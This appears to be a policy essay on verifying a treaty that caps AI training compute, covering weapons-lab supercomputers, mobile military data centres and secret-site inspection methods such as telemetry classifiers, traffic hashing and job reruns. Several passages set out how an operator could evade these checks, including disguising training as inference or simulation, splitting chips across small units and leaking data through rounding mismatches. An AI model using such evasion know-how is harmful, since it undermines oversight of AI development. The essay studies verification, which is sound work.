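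Both sides would have to trust that the restriction worked, so it would need to be built into the hardware or into software that the operator could not change. It would also interfere with legitimate work, because code-breaking relies mainly on whole-number arithmetic and some simulations use lower-precision numbers where they can.

### Limits on links between chips

In an example from Scher and Thiergart, slow links between groups of 128 chips let each group send out only 125 kilobytes per second. This is enough for a model's text output, but ordinary training would need around 1.5 million times as much. Better methods for training over slow links might cut that by a factor of 10,000, but training would still need about 150 times what the link could carry.

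The method depends on the permitted work needing little communication, which is true of answering users' questions but not of a large simulation. At 125 kilobytes per second, one gigabyte takes more than two hours to send, and a simulation might have to exchange that much after each of its many steps. The limit would split El Capitan into 348 groups of 128 chips, and no single simulation could use them all efficiently. Each group could still break the ban within months, so the limit would hinder the machine's ordinary work more than it would hinder a violator willing to wait.

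### Classifying work from outside

Inspectors might instead try to recognize training from measurements such as power use and temperature, without seeing the code. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed this as unsolved. Two experiments in 2026 made substantial progress on it.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is more relevant to supercomputers. Rahman works at MIRI, which wants such monitoring to succeed. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, during 1,404 runs of different programs. Of these runs, 65 were scientific computing, such as simulations of many bodies attracting each other. Their classifier told training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, and about 3 percent of the non-training runs set off a false alarm. At that rate, a laboratory running 1,000 non-training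 jobs a day would have about 30 false alarms a day, and inspectors might have to look at secret programs to resolve them.

They also tried to fool the classifier with 20 types of disguise, some of which made training resemble calculations common in simulation. They tested each type on a classifier trained on only the other 19. The average detection rate stayed above 90 percent, but in the hardest cases it fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

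Every test in this experiment used Nvidia chips, with at most eight in one machine. Classifiers trained on one Nvidia data-center chip worked well on others, but those trained on gaming cards often failed on data-center chips. El Capitan uses AMD processors, so inspectors would need new recordings from those processors before relying on the method there. They would also need protection against false readings, because the operator controls the software that reports them.

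Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that last problem by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the disguises, their improved detector caught at least 99 percent of attempts, even when it had not seen that disguise before. The fourth mixed inference with LoRA, which trains a small addition to an existing model. The detector caught between 48 and 88 percent of these attempts, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule to detect the dip in power during each update.

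These results are encouraging for detecting new models, since LoRA cannot train one from scratch. But the experiment used a single chip, and an operator at a weapons laboratory would disguise training as simulation. The slowdown from a disguise would also deter the operator very little. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, and a 69 percent loss would lengthen El Capitan's six-hour run to about 20 hours.

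Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors see the code only while they record the pattern of a permitted job. This suits a company that runs a few models millions of times, but it suits a weapons laboratory less well because inspectors would need to see the code again for every new type of simulation.

### Repeating declared jobs

Rerunning sampled jobs could also work for simulations, because long simulations regularly save their state to recover from failures. Baker and colleagues propose picking two successive saved states at random, rerunning the simulation from the first, and comparing the result with the second. This would give stronger evidence than a power pattern because it checks the calculation itself.

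The result can vary slightly with the chip model and random effects in the hardware, so inspectors have to allow for some variation. A dishonest operator could also have the program load answers prepared in advance. In AI training, inspectors can catch some such tricks by testing a model's recall of its most recent training data. Physics simulations have no equivalent test, so inspectors would depend more on examining the code.

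Even a perfect rerun would show only that a job was real. If the laboratory declared a 24-hour simulation that actually took 18 hours, El Capitan could use the other six to train a model with 10^24 FLOP. A simple power meter might not reveal this, since the chips would be busy all day. Baker and colleagues note that the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the program. Inspectors would have to time the reruns on the same kind of chip and look for unnecessary calculations that made a job seem longer.

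Inspectors would also have to account for nearly all the machine's time to rule out a small run. El Capitan's processors provide about 390 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 278,000 of them, or 0.07 percent. If inspectors checked random pieces of the declared work, they would need to check about 4,200 for a 95 percent chance of including part of one such run. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use about 71 percent of a year's chip-hours, so inspectors could rule it out by confirming other work for about 30 percent of the time.

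Rerunning a job also requires giving someone its code. Under the treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website, the international agency would repeat jobs at its own facility, so El Capitan's operators would have to send the agency programs that simulate nuclear weapons. The MIRI draft specifies only that its technical body would coordinate the reruns, so they could take place inside the laboratory, with the usual difficulties of inspecting a secret site.

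### Laboratories that also train AI

A weapons laboratory cannot simply promise that its computers do no AI work. LLNL, for example, commissioned Matrix in 2025 and describes it as designed for both high-performance computing and AI. Matrix has 112 H100s, seven times MIRI's limit. They could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a day and reach the banned amount in a little over three months.

A single project can also combine AI and simulation. Scientists can train a neural network on the results of many simulations so that it predicts new results much faster than simulation would. Baker and colleagues suggest replacing a conventional calculation with a neural network as one way to make the work easier to verify, because inspectors could then use methods developed for AI.

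Under the MIRI draft, this could cause the laboratory further problems. The draft permits AI research for specific scientific uses, but the limits on training still apply unless the technical body grants an exception. Within 15 minutes, a training run on El Capitan could pass the level above which runs need American and Chinese approval. For approval, the laboratory would have to hand over its training code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data. If the data came from warhead simulations, the US government would almost certainly refuse.

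Permitted AI projects on classified supercomputers would set off an alarm for any training, so inspectors would need to estimate the size of a training run as well as recognize it. Keeping AI on separate machines would help, because inspectors could check a small AI cluster closely and use other methods on the simulation machine. LLNL already lists Matrix in a different zone from El Capitan.

### Exempting, capping or verifying

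Exempting these machines because they do other work would leave a gap, since El Capitan could train a forbidden model in under nine hours, which its operators could easily spare. If El Capitan is equivalent to 44,500 H100s, it would alone exceed the roughly 32,000 H100-equivalents that, on the earlier calculation, could be exempt even under an agreement limited to warnings of very large runs. At the minimum estimate of 11,300, it would fit within that allowance, but three such machines would exceed it.

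A state could also avoid the problem by returning to general-purpose processors, but matching El Capitan's peak performance would take about 260 copies of Dane. Their processors alone would draw around 280 megawatts, compared with El Capitan's peak draw of 34.8 megawatts.

Capping these machines is more practical. States could exempt a published list of machines, agree not to expand them, and restrict their precision where the work allowed it. Rivals would then know the most that the exempt machines could do. This could be enough for an agreement that capped training at 10^27 FLOP, since a run of that size would take El Capitan many months in half precision and more than a decade in 64-bit. It would not be enough for a halt at 10^24, because El Capitan could exceed that limit within days at either precision.

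A halt would therefore depend on verification, and the methods that can distinguish simulation from training without revealing the code have not yet worked on a machine of this size. Under the draft, any chips that inspectors cannot adequately check must be switched off. Switching off El Capitan would interrupt work on maintaining the American nuclear arsenal. The United States would probably prevent this, and it could do so without leaving the agreement, because as a member of the executive council it could veto the technical body's decision. China could do the same for its own machines.

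## Military computers that move

The MIRI draft assumes that a covered cluster has an address, which inspectors might need to be able to reach within 12 hours. Neither a warship at sea nor a satellite can meet that condition.

Armed forces put processors on ships, aircraft and vehicles because results from a distant data center may arrive too late, or not at all if an enemy jams the connection. Processing data close to the sensors that collect it is called edge computing.

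### What fits on a drone, a truck or a ship

Power supply limits the size of most mobile processors. An H100-equivalent draws about one kilowatt by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, so a unit at the 16-chip limit needs about 16 kilowatts. A ship or a towed generator can supply that, but a small drone cannot.

NVIDIA sells small modules called Jetson for robots and drones. It advertises one of them, the AGX Orin, at 275 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The draft's formula gives 275 × 8 = 2,200, or 0.14 of an H100. The true value is lower because NVIDIA's figure assumes that the chip can skip calculations involving zeros, which the formula does not allow for.

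The table converts hardware that a military could carry. The times assume 10^15 operations per second for each H100-equivalent.

| Hardware | Possible carrier | H100-equivalents | Above the limit of 16? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin module | Drone or vehicle | under 0.14 | No | over 200 years |
| One H100 | Satellite or aircraft | 1 | No | 32 years |
| One server with eight H100s | Ship, aircraft or field shelter | 8 | No | 4 years |
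| Two such servers | Ship or field shelter | 16 | No, exactly at it | 2 years |
| Three such servers | Ship or field shelter | 24 | Yes | 16 months |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | Ship or container | at least 72 | Yes | at most 5 months |
| A 12-meter container of chips | Truck or ship | about 100 | Yes | 4 months |

A single modern rack is therefore enough to make a ship a covered cluster. Under the draft, a navy would have to declare the ship as a facility, leave the rack ashore, or negotiate a special rule.

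Satellites are still far below the limit. The American company Starcloud put one H100 into orbit on a civilian satellite in November 2025. Inspectors cannot visit a satellite, so they would have to count its chips before launch. A constellation could be a covered cluster if its satellites held enough chips and had fast enough links between them.

The draft's memory limit could cover groups of drones that have little computing power. An AGX Orin has 64 gigabytes of memory, so 21 of them hold 1,344 gigabytes, more than the 1,280 that the draft allows. If negotiators counted this memory, 21 drones in one hangar, each carrying one Orin, would be a covered cluster until a few took off, though together they would be only about as fast as three H100s. Negotiators could avoid this by excluding any processor far slower than an H100, but inspectors would then need some way to notice if a state moved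 thousands of modules from drones into one building.

### The push for portable data centers

Fighting between the United States and Iran in 2026 increased interest in larger mobile units. In April, The Washington Times (2026) reported that the US military had used AI in combat operations against Iran, and that data centers in the Gulf had become targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who oversaw the campaign, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

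The San Francisco company Armada sells a portable data center called the Galleon, and has fielded one as an intelligence server aboard a US Navy warship. Armada's chief executive, Dan Wright, wants the military to "stockpile AI in a box" at strategic locations around the world. He predicts that by 2028 two-thirds of all data will be generated and processed outside traditional data centers. Wright has a commercial interest in this view, but a navy rear admiral also praised modular data centers after an exercise in 2025.

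The Washington Times gives no chip count for the Galleon. A full 12-meter container could hold about 100 H100-equivalents, but a unit that only sorts sensor data might need one or two servers. A Galleon on a warship could be well under the MIRI limit or at about six times the limit, and a photograph of the outside would not show which.

Two of the Galleon's features would worry inspectors. Its operators can program it to wipe its data, for example if an enemy is about to capture it. This protects secrets but would destroy any record of what the chips had computed. The unit can first send its data to another portable data center in the same network. Sending a backup might not make the two units a single cluster under the draft, but several Galleons that shared one job would count together.

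Tyler Sweatt, who runs the software company Second Front Systems, advises the military to start building a distributed system now rather than wait for a complete solution. If armed forces follow that advice, hundreds of mobile units could be in use before negotiators write rules for them.

### One hundred units of 15 chips

An army could get around the size threshold the same way a company could, by splitting its chips among small sites. For example, 100 field units with 15 H100s each would have 1,500 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight days at full efficiency.

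Slow links make an eight-day training run unrealistic. In ordinary training, each unit would have to share its changes to the model after every step. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Over 100,000 steps, each unit would have to send 140 gigabytes every 6.7 seconds, or about 170 gigabits per second. Over a satellite link of 100 megabits per second, sending the data alone would take about 35 years.

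Units can send much less data if they train separately for many steps before combining their changes, and if they round off the numbers they exchange. In 2024, the American company Prime Intellect used both methods to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers spread over three continents. Each server had eight H100s, half of what the MIRI draft would let an owner keep undeclared. The company reported 400 times less traffic than in ordinary training, with the chips busy at least 83 percent of the time.

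A 400-fold saving would cut the army's sending time from 35 years to about a month, if the method worked as well with 100 units and a model seven times larger. Training INTELLECT-1 took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 6 percent of the draft's limit, and its servers had much better connections than a unit in the field. With the 10,000-fold saving that Scher and Thiergart allow for, sending would take 31 hours and could fit within the eight days.

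Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training as a core difficulty of verification. Public experiments with such training have not yet reached the worst case that Harack and colleagues plan for, but they show that a rule cannot rely on slow links for long.

The army could also avoid slow links by driving its 100 units to one depot, connecting them with fast cables and training an AI model for eight days. An undeclared gathering would break the draft's rules, but from above the depot might look like any other army storage site. The units would be away from the field during that time, which a government at peace could accept more easily than one at war.

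### Why rules for weapons are harder

A limit on training need not regulate how a weapon behaves, but some other proposed rules would, such as a ban on letting AI decide when to fire. In an Oxford study, Harack and colleagues conclude that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in weapons "faces severe political challenges", even with the best methods they could find.

The main reason is that almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. To show that AI cannot fire a missile, a state would have to reveal how the controls work on every missile of that type. To show that a drone has too little computing power to operate alone, it would have to reveal the drone's processor, memory or battery.

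Software is also hard to monitor, because even if inspectors approved a drone's model, the owner could load a different one the next day. A device might prove which model it holds by giving a digital fingerprint, but Harack and colleagues think the hardware for this does not exist yet and might take several years of focused work to develop. Permanently locking one model into a device would prevent updates, which armies make often. A third approach, which needs the least new technology, is to have each weapon log what it does and let a neutral facility check the logs later, perhaps after a war. States might still refuse, because human evaluators would learn about their operations and a rival might not trust proof that arrived years late.

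A chip rule avoids most of this problem if it ignores small processors. Inspectors would have no reason to open a drone whose processor has a seventh of an H100's computing power, since it would need over 200 years to reach the training limit. The difficult cases are larger computers that travel with armed forces but are not weapons, such as servers on a ship or in a container behind the front line.

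### How START handled mobile missiles

Arms control has dealt with weapons that move. The Soviet Union kept some of its intercontinental missiles on trucks and trains so that an enemy could not easily destroy them, and the United States wanted to know how many there were. The START I treaty of 1991 let the launchers move but required each side to declare how many it had and where they were based.

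The *START Treaty* limited each side to 6,000 warheads on its deployed missiles and bombers, of which no more than 1,100 could be on mobile land-based missiles. Each side had to base its road-mobile launchers in "restricted areas" of at most five square kilometers, with no more than ten launchers in each. The launchers could leave these areas to move around much larger deployment areas.

Each mobile missile also carried a unique production number. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* specifies that the owner applied the number with its own technology and gave the data to the other side, so no foreign device had to touch the missile. When the declared data changed, the owner had to notify the other side. The State Department's *Notification Protocol* required the notice to include what had changed, where and when, the missile's number, and the coordinates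 of the deployment area.

The *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* also capped transporter-loaders, the vehicles that carry missiles and load them onto launchers, at 30 for all road-mobile missiles. No more than six of these vehicles could be outside deployment areas and test ranges.

In a crisis, a side could send its launchers out in an "operational dispersal" and suspend its notifications until the dispersal ended. The treaty therefore required less openness when secrecy mattered most to the owner.

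Baker finds no known major failure in the system that verified START and its successor, New START. The evidence is limited because there were at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Still, two rival militaries accepted rules on hidden, moving weapons that mattered more to them than any field computer does today.

### Caps and tags

A cap on total numbers is the START measure that carries over most easily. If each container holds 100 H100-equivalents, the tolerances worked out earlier would allow about 160 unmonitored containers under a training cap of 10^27 FLOP and about 320 under a notice agreement. A complete halt can leave only 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so it would allow no unmonitored containers.

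The cap would have to include units in storage, or a state could keep any number in warehouses. New START's limit of 800 covers both deployed and nondeployed missile launchers and heavy bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). The cap would also have to count chips rather than boxes, because an owner could replace an old rack with one several times faster.

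Tags would need a similar change, because a number on a container does not identify the chips inside the way a number on a missile identifies the whole weapon. Inspectors would need the identity of every chip, about 100 in a full container, and a seal that showed whether anyone had opened the container. The owner could apply the seals itself, as START allowed for missile numbers, but the other side would want to test whether someone could copy or reattach them.

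War would make the register unreliable. If a warship sank with 100 chips aboard, inspectors could not certify that the chips were destroyed, so under the MIRI draft they could stay on the register indefinitely and count against the owner's cap. Negotiators could accept the navy's word for the loss, but a state could then report chips as sunk and move them to a secret site. Wreckage or other physical evidence might settle some cases, and a small fixed allowance for unproven losses could cover the rest.

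### Bases, returns and notice of movement

Judging by START's restricted areas, a state could declare a home base for each mobile unit without revealing where the unit went. START's limit of ten launchers per area would be too loose for chips, because ten full containers at one base could reach 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days if cables connected them. The bases would need a lower limit, resident inspectors or cameras.

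Requiring units to return for inspection would limit how long each could work unobserved. A container with 100 H100-equivalents that came back every 90 days could perform at most 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP between inspections, just under the threshold for the ban on new training. But it could pass the draft's lower limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP, in 12 days. Inspections every 30 days would not prevent that, and weekly inspections would make the unit useless on long deployments. Inspections would mainly show that the chips were still there, so inspectors would also need a tamper-proof record of what the chips had computed.

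Harack and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement, which they describe as highly speculative. Both sides would inspect a container in a shared facility and fit it with sensors that detect tampering. The owner could then take it anywhere. The container would keep sending evidence about its chips through the owner's network, which would hide the container's location. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring the container back.

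A ship that keeps radio silence could not meet that last condition. The sensors could also reveal the container's location. Harack and colleagues imagine a rival setting off electromagnetic pulses or small earthquakes from different places and comparing when the sensors registered them. Shielding, less precise sensors and delayed reports might reduce the risk. Engineers could not open the container for repairs in the field, so it would need spare capacity to keep working when chips failed.

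Notice of movement is the hardest requirement to apply to military computers that move. If a voyage counted as a transfer of chips under the MIRI draft, a navy would have to announce it two weeks in advance and let foreign officials block it. Even in an emergency, it would have to report the voyage soon afterward. Militaries would more easily accept START's approach, which is to report changes in bases and numbers but not every trip.

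START's crisis exception would be dangerous in a chip treaty, because if both sides could suspend reporting during a dispersal, 1,500 H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden run in only eight days together. A chip treaty could instead suspend position reports but still ban gatherings of more than a few units.

### Limits on linking

Connected chips can do things that none of them could do alone. START needed no rule against connecting missiles, because connecting them adds no such capability. A treaty that copied only the START rules would therefore not address the problem of aggregating chips.

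One answer is to limit how much data each unit can send. At the 125 kilobytes per second in Scher and Thiergart's example, the 100 field units would need about 130 days to send the data for a run of 10^24 FLOP, even with the 10,000-fold saving. The army would keep much of the value of edge computing, because it turns bulky video and sensor readings into short reports. The limit could apply only to outgoing data, so units could still receive video freely.

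But a commander might have good reasons to send more, such as moving a unit's data to another unit before the first one wipes itself. One terabyte would take about three months to send at that speed, too long for that transfer to work. Inspectors would also have to trust the limiting device for as long as the unit was away, and the device would be useless if soldiers could bypass it with a cable.

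Negotiators could also restrict the fast switches and cables that join many servers into one machine, much as START restricted transporter-loaders. A field unit needs this equipment inside each box but needs it less between boxes. The rule would be easier to check at a home base than at sea.

Harack and colleagues suggest a division of work that would suit such limits, in which states use mobile containers only to run finished models and do all major development in large data centers at known locations. A state that broke the agreement would risk attack on its development centers but could expect to keep some of its mobile computing, so its rival would have less to gain from striking first. This arrangement would let militaries hide the computers they fight with, but only if both governments believe that training new models could shift the balance of power and running existing ones could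 not.

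## Inspecting a secret site without exposing its secrets

Inspectors may never get access to a computer on a warship. They could physically reach the racks at a classified data center, but the evidence they need may contain the secrets the site exists to protect.

Inspectors might want to confirm that 1,000 chips at an intelligence agency are running an existing model rather than training a new one. The most direct proof would be the model itself and a record of its inputs and outputs. But the analysts' questions would show whom the agency was watching, and a model tuned on secret documents could reveal parts of them. At a code-breaking center, the program running on the chips would show which ciphers the agency could break. Even a power meter could show a surge of work before a military operation, and inspectors who walked through the building would learn where its cameras and cables were.

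The owner therefore has good reasons to hold back evidence. A state that was cheating would give the same reasons.

### Article VII, paragraph 5

The MIRI draft covers inspections of secret sites in one paragraph. The agreement's technical body would choose checks for each cluster based on how sensitive it was and how likely its owner was to use it for AI. At sensitive sites, it might use more automated checks, give foreign inspectors less physical access, and set stricter security rules for inspectors who did enter.

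Scher and colleagues give two reasons for the lighter access. A data center that previously trained frontier models needs closer monitoring than one that never did, and militaries would more easily accept a less intrusive agreement. The lighter access would not lower the standard of proof. Executive council members would work with the military or agency concerned to get the information the technical body needed.

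Some states might see this as unfair, as Scher and colleagues fear. A bank with 5,000 chips might have foreign inspectors in its building all year, while an army with the same number might admit them twice. A country with mostly commercial data centers would then be more open to its rivals than one with mostly military ones.

The paragraph also conflicts with the draft's assessment of current technology. Scher and colleagues think today's chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. They conclude that, until better technology is ready, inspectors would have to monitor the chips continuously on site or the owner would have to switch them off. A secret site would therefore need equipment that stayed in the building, did the inspectors' work and sent out almost no information.

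### Fingerprinting the traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose such equipment. It relies on hashes, which are short strings of digits that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. The system would work like this:

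1. Guards and cameras make sure that the only cables leaving the cluster run through a monitoring device.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each message where the owner could hide a signal, such as port numbers, and sends messages on at fixed intervals so that their timing carries no code.
3. The device calculates a hash of the contents and sends the inspectors only that.
4. A glass splitter on the inspectors' fiber gives the owner a copy of everything they receive, so the owner can confirm that only hashes left the site.
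5. The owner stores the full traffic.
6. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data in a sealed room.

The overwriting needs random numbers. If one side chose them alone, it could use them to pass a message, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built.

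Storing a year of traffic from 100,000 GPUs would take at most 1,260 petabytes, on drives costing about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put below 1 percent of the cost of the data center. They expect a demonstration device, which nobody has built, to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. A software simulation ran at 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second of a typical link, although other researchers have built equipment that scrubs traffic at that higher speed.

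The estimates assume a commercial chatbot that sends out more data than it receives. A center that analyzes satellite images would receive far more than it sent out, and its owner would have to store all of it. Baker and colleagues note that stored data creates its own confidentiality problems, and an agency that normally deletes its records would have to keep an archive that spies would want.

Hashes can also reveal a little about the messages. An inspector could hash many likely short messages in advance and look for matches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip could identify any meaningful passage shorter than about seven tokens within a month, and they recommend hashing at least ten tokens at a time. Military messages in a fixed format would be easier to guess, so they would need to be hashed in longer passages. The number of hashes would still show how busy the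 site was, unless the owner kept the traffic constant with dummy messages.

Fingerprinting would make a forbidden model hard to use, because the model's answers would have to leave through the monitored cables and would not match a rerun of the declared model. It would not stop anyone from training a forbidden model inside the cluster. At a secret site the users might work in the same building, so the monitored boundary would have to surround the chips and exclude the offices. Guards would also have to stop staff from carrying drives out.

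### Sampling and the work that nobody recorded

Random sampling works for traffic records as it does for declared jobs. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96 percent chance of catching an owner who falsified one record in a thousand, regardless of the site's size. The owner could not rewrite the records after learning which ones the inspectors had picked, because the inspectors would already have the hashes.

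For a fixed amount of forbidden training, the size of the site does matter, as it did for El Capitan. If the owner of 10,000 H100s hid a run of 10^24 FLOP by falsifying the records for that share of a year's work, inspectors making 3,200 checks would almost certainly find a false record. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would be a smaller share of the year's work, so the chance would fall to 64 percent, and inspectors would need about three times as many checks to raise it above 95 percent.

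An owner could also leave the run out of the records and claim that the chips were idle. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, who also led the fingerprinting study, suggests filling the cluster's memory with random data and demanding random pieces of it back within a short deadline. This would leave no room to store a half-trained model. Wiping the working memory of a group of racks would take tens of minutes and wiping its drives would take hours, so a military center on constant alert might refuse the interruption. Experiments with these wipes are at an early stage, and Cankaya knows of no test showing that the deadline can distinguish data held in a server's own memory from data held in its neighbor's.

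### Repeating the work

Inspectors would test the sampled records by rerunning the jobs on a computer that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart considered hard to provide. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Other researchers have shown that a factory could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that this would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

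*A system overview* proposes using at least three computers, supplied by the owner, the inspectors and a third party, so that no shared computer is needed. They would sit in a sealed room inside the owner's data center and receive the same data through split fibers. Each would repeat the job and check it against the rules. Nothing would leave the room unless their results matched, and normally the only output would be the hashes the inspectors had asked about.

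A small, simple computer in each set would send the job to a powerful AI chip without revealing the answer the owner had claimed, then compare the chip's answer with the claimed one. A sabotaged AI chip could not pass a false job because it would not know which answer to fake.

The results must match exactly. Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding in a different order gives a slightly different total. If inspectors accept small mismatches, the owner can hide information in them, at roughly 0.1 bits per token by Cankaya and colleagues' estimate. At that rate, the owner of a cluster of 200,000 busy GPUs could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, it would take about 15 months at a secret site with 1,000 GPUs, so this weakness matters much less at small sites.

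In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most of this variation disappears if the owner records the chip type, the exact model, the software versions, how the chips shared the work and how many requests they handled at once. Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chip types on ordinary processors. In one test, the program matched all 71 million intermediate results.

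Checking 3,200 typical chatbot exchanges would take about three server processors running for a day, or at least 30 with the extra work of imitation. In a pessimistic case, with ten times as many exchanges and much longer ones, the check would take 275 processors, or at least 2,750 with imitation.

Cankaya tested only inference on Nvidia chips. Training often uses operations that finish in a different order each time, although developers can avoid them. The method would therefore suit an agency that runs trained models on Nvidia hardware, but not yet one that tunes its own models. It would also not yet suit El Capitan, whose AMD processors would need their own imitation program.

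Secrecy is also harder to protect in this room than anywhere else on the site, because a computer supplied by a rival government would process the agency's questions in plain text. The owner would have to believe that no information could get out. A device could fake failures as signals, leaking one bit each time, so the two sides would have to agree on a maximum number of faults.

They would also need a procedure for honest errors. Cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray might cause a failed match, and finding the cause could require the owner to reveal more. *A system overview* leaves this procedure to later negotiation.

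*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes two other methods that would avoid having foreign computers read secrets. One is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can certify which program it ran. It is fast, but both sides must trust the chip's maker, and China would have little reason to accept an American company's word about an American military site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds the technology currently better suited to checking single GPUs than a full training run.

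A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing its private inputs. It doesn't require trust in the hardware, but it is slow. *A system overview* cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 3,200 such proofs would take the chip about a month. Standard zero-knowledge proofs also reveal the model's design and don't reproduce the rounding of the original chips.

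### Keeping signals in

All of this fails if information can leave the cluster by another route. Hidden equipment could send data as radio waves, as vibrations in the floor or cooling water, or as electrical signals in the power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes a metal enclosure around every eight racks, with radio jammers, sensors and filters on the power lines. Cooling water would fall through air inside a tank to stop it from carrying sound. A glass plate under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel.

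The equipment for eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price. That excludes guards and any racks that inspectors might take apart to look for hidden devices. Taking apart a sample of ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars. These figures come from three weeks of research, and nobody has built a prototype.

The estimate is low partly because MIRI would tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, an owner would need more than three years to smuggle out a model with 70 billion parameters. But a leak to the inspectors at that rate would be disastrous, because it could carry a 256-bit encryption key in a twentieth of a second. The sealed room with the inspectors' computers would therefore need far stronger protection than the rest of the site, which is more practical because the room might hold only three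 racks. Sensors across the rest of the site would send the inspectors only an alarm.

### What arms inspectors have done at secret sites

The oldest solution is for inspectors to stay outside the site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could weigh large vehicles and sometimes x-ray them, but they could not enter the factories.

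The inspectors also had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, they did this by measuring neutrons, without needing the missile's design. Both sides relied on these checks for years.

Inspectors at Votkinsk monitored the gate for something the size of a truck. Gate monitoring would also work for chips, because a server is hard to hide, but not for models, which can be carried out on a pocket-sized drive.

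Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, a member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, including a military one. A procedure called managed access lets the inspected state protect its secrets. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in some other way.

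No state appears to have demanded a challenge inspection since the convention took effect, so managed access remains untested in the kind of inspection that matters most here. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to demand one when the suspected state has a powerful patron. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would help with a secret data center only if false alarms were rare, because each one would bring foreign inspectors to the site.

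Managed access also relies on hiding a site's secrets without hiding what inspectors came to check, which a computer doesn't allow. Inspectors can test a chemical plant for a nerve agent while a sheet covers the machinery, but if a data center's operators log off the computers, they hide the activity being inspected. The more useful model is the limit on chemical tests, which lets inspectors learn only whether something forbidden is present.

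### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors wanted to confirm that a container held plutonium from a weapon, but a full radiation reading could reveal the weapon's design. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* describes the problem as proving that an item matches its declaration without revealing any of its classified characteristics. To solve it, researchers built instruments with a computer between the detector and the inspector. The computer analyzed the secret reading and showed only whether the item passed an agreed test, such as whether the plutonium was weapons-grade.

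The main international effort was the Trilateral Initiative, which Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran from 1996 to 2002. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) explained that the IAEA wanted to inspect material that still held weapon secrets because converting it to an unclassified form was slow and expensive, and states could place it under inspection much sooner without converting it first. A joint technical team began work in December 1997 and was still developing its instruments almost four years later, when Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) published *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*.

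The instruments worked in tests. Sandia National Laboratories built one for START III, a planned treaty that the United States and Russia never concluded, and tested it in 1999 at Pantex, the plant that assembles American warheads, according to Sandia's *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (2007).

At another demonstration, before a Russian delegation, the operators first measured two unclassified samples with the readings visible, to show that the system worked. They then hid the readings and measured a real weapon component. Next they measured an unclassified sample that the Russians had picked, to show that the system still gave the right answer. Finally, they showed that it shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier.

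No state used the Trilateral Initiative's system for actual inspections. The initiative never set a target for how much material it would cover, and neither the United States nor Russia put the model agreement into force. The technology had solved much of the secrecy problem by then, but inspections still depended on governments being willing to accept them.

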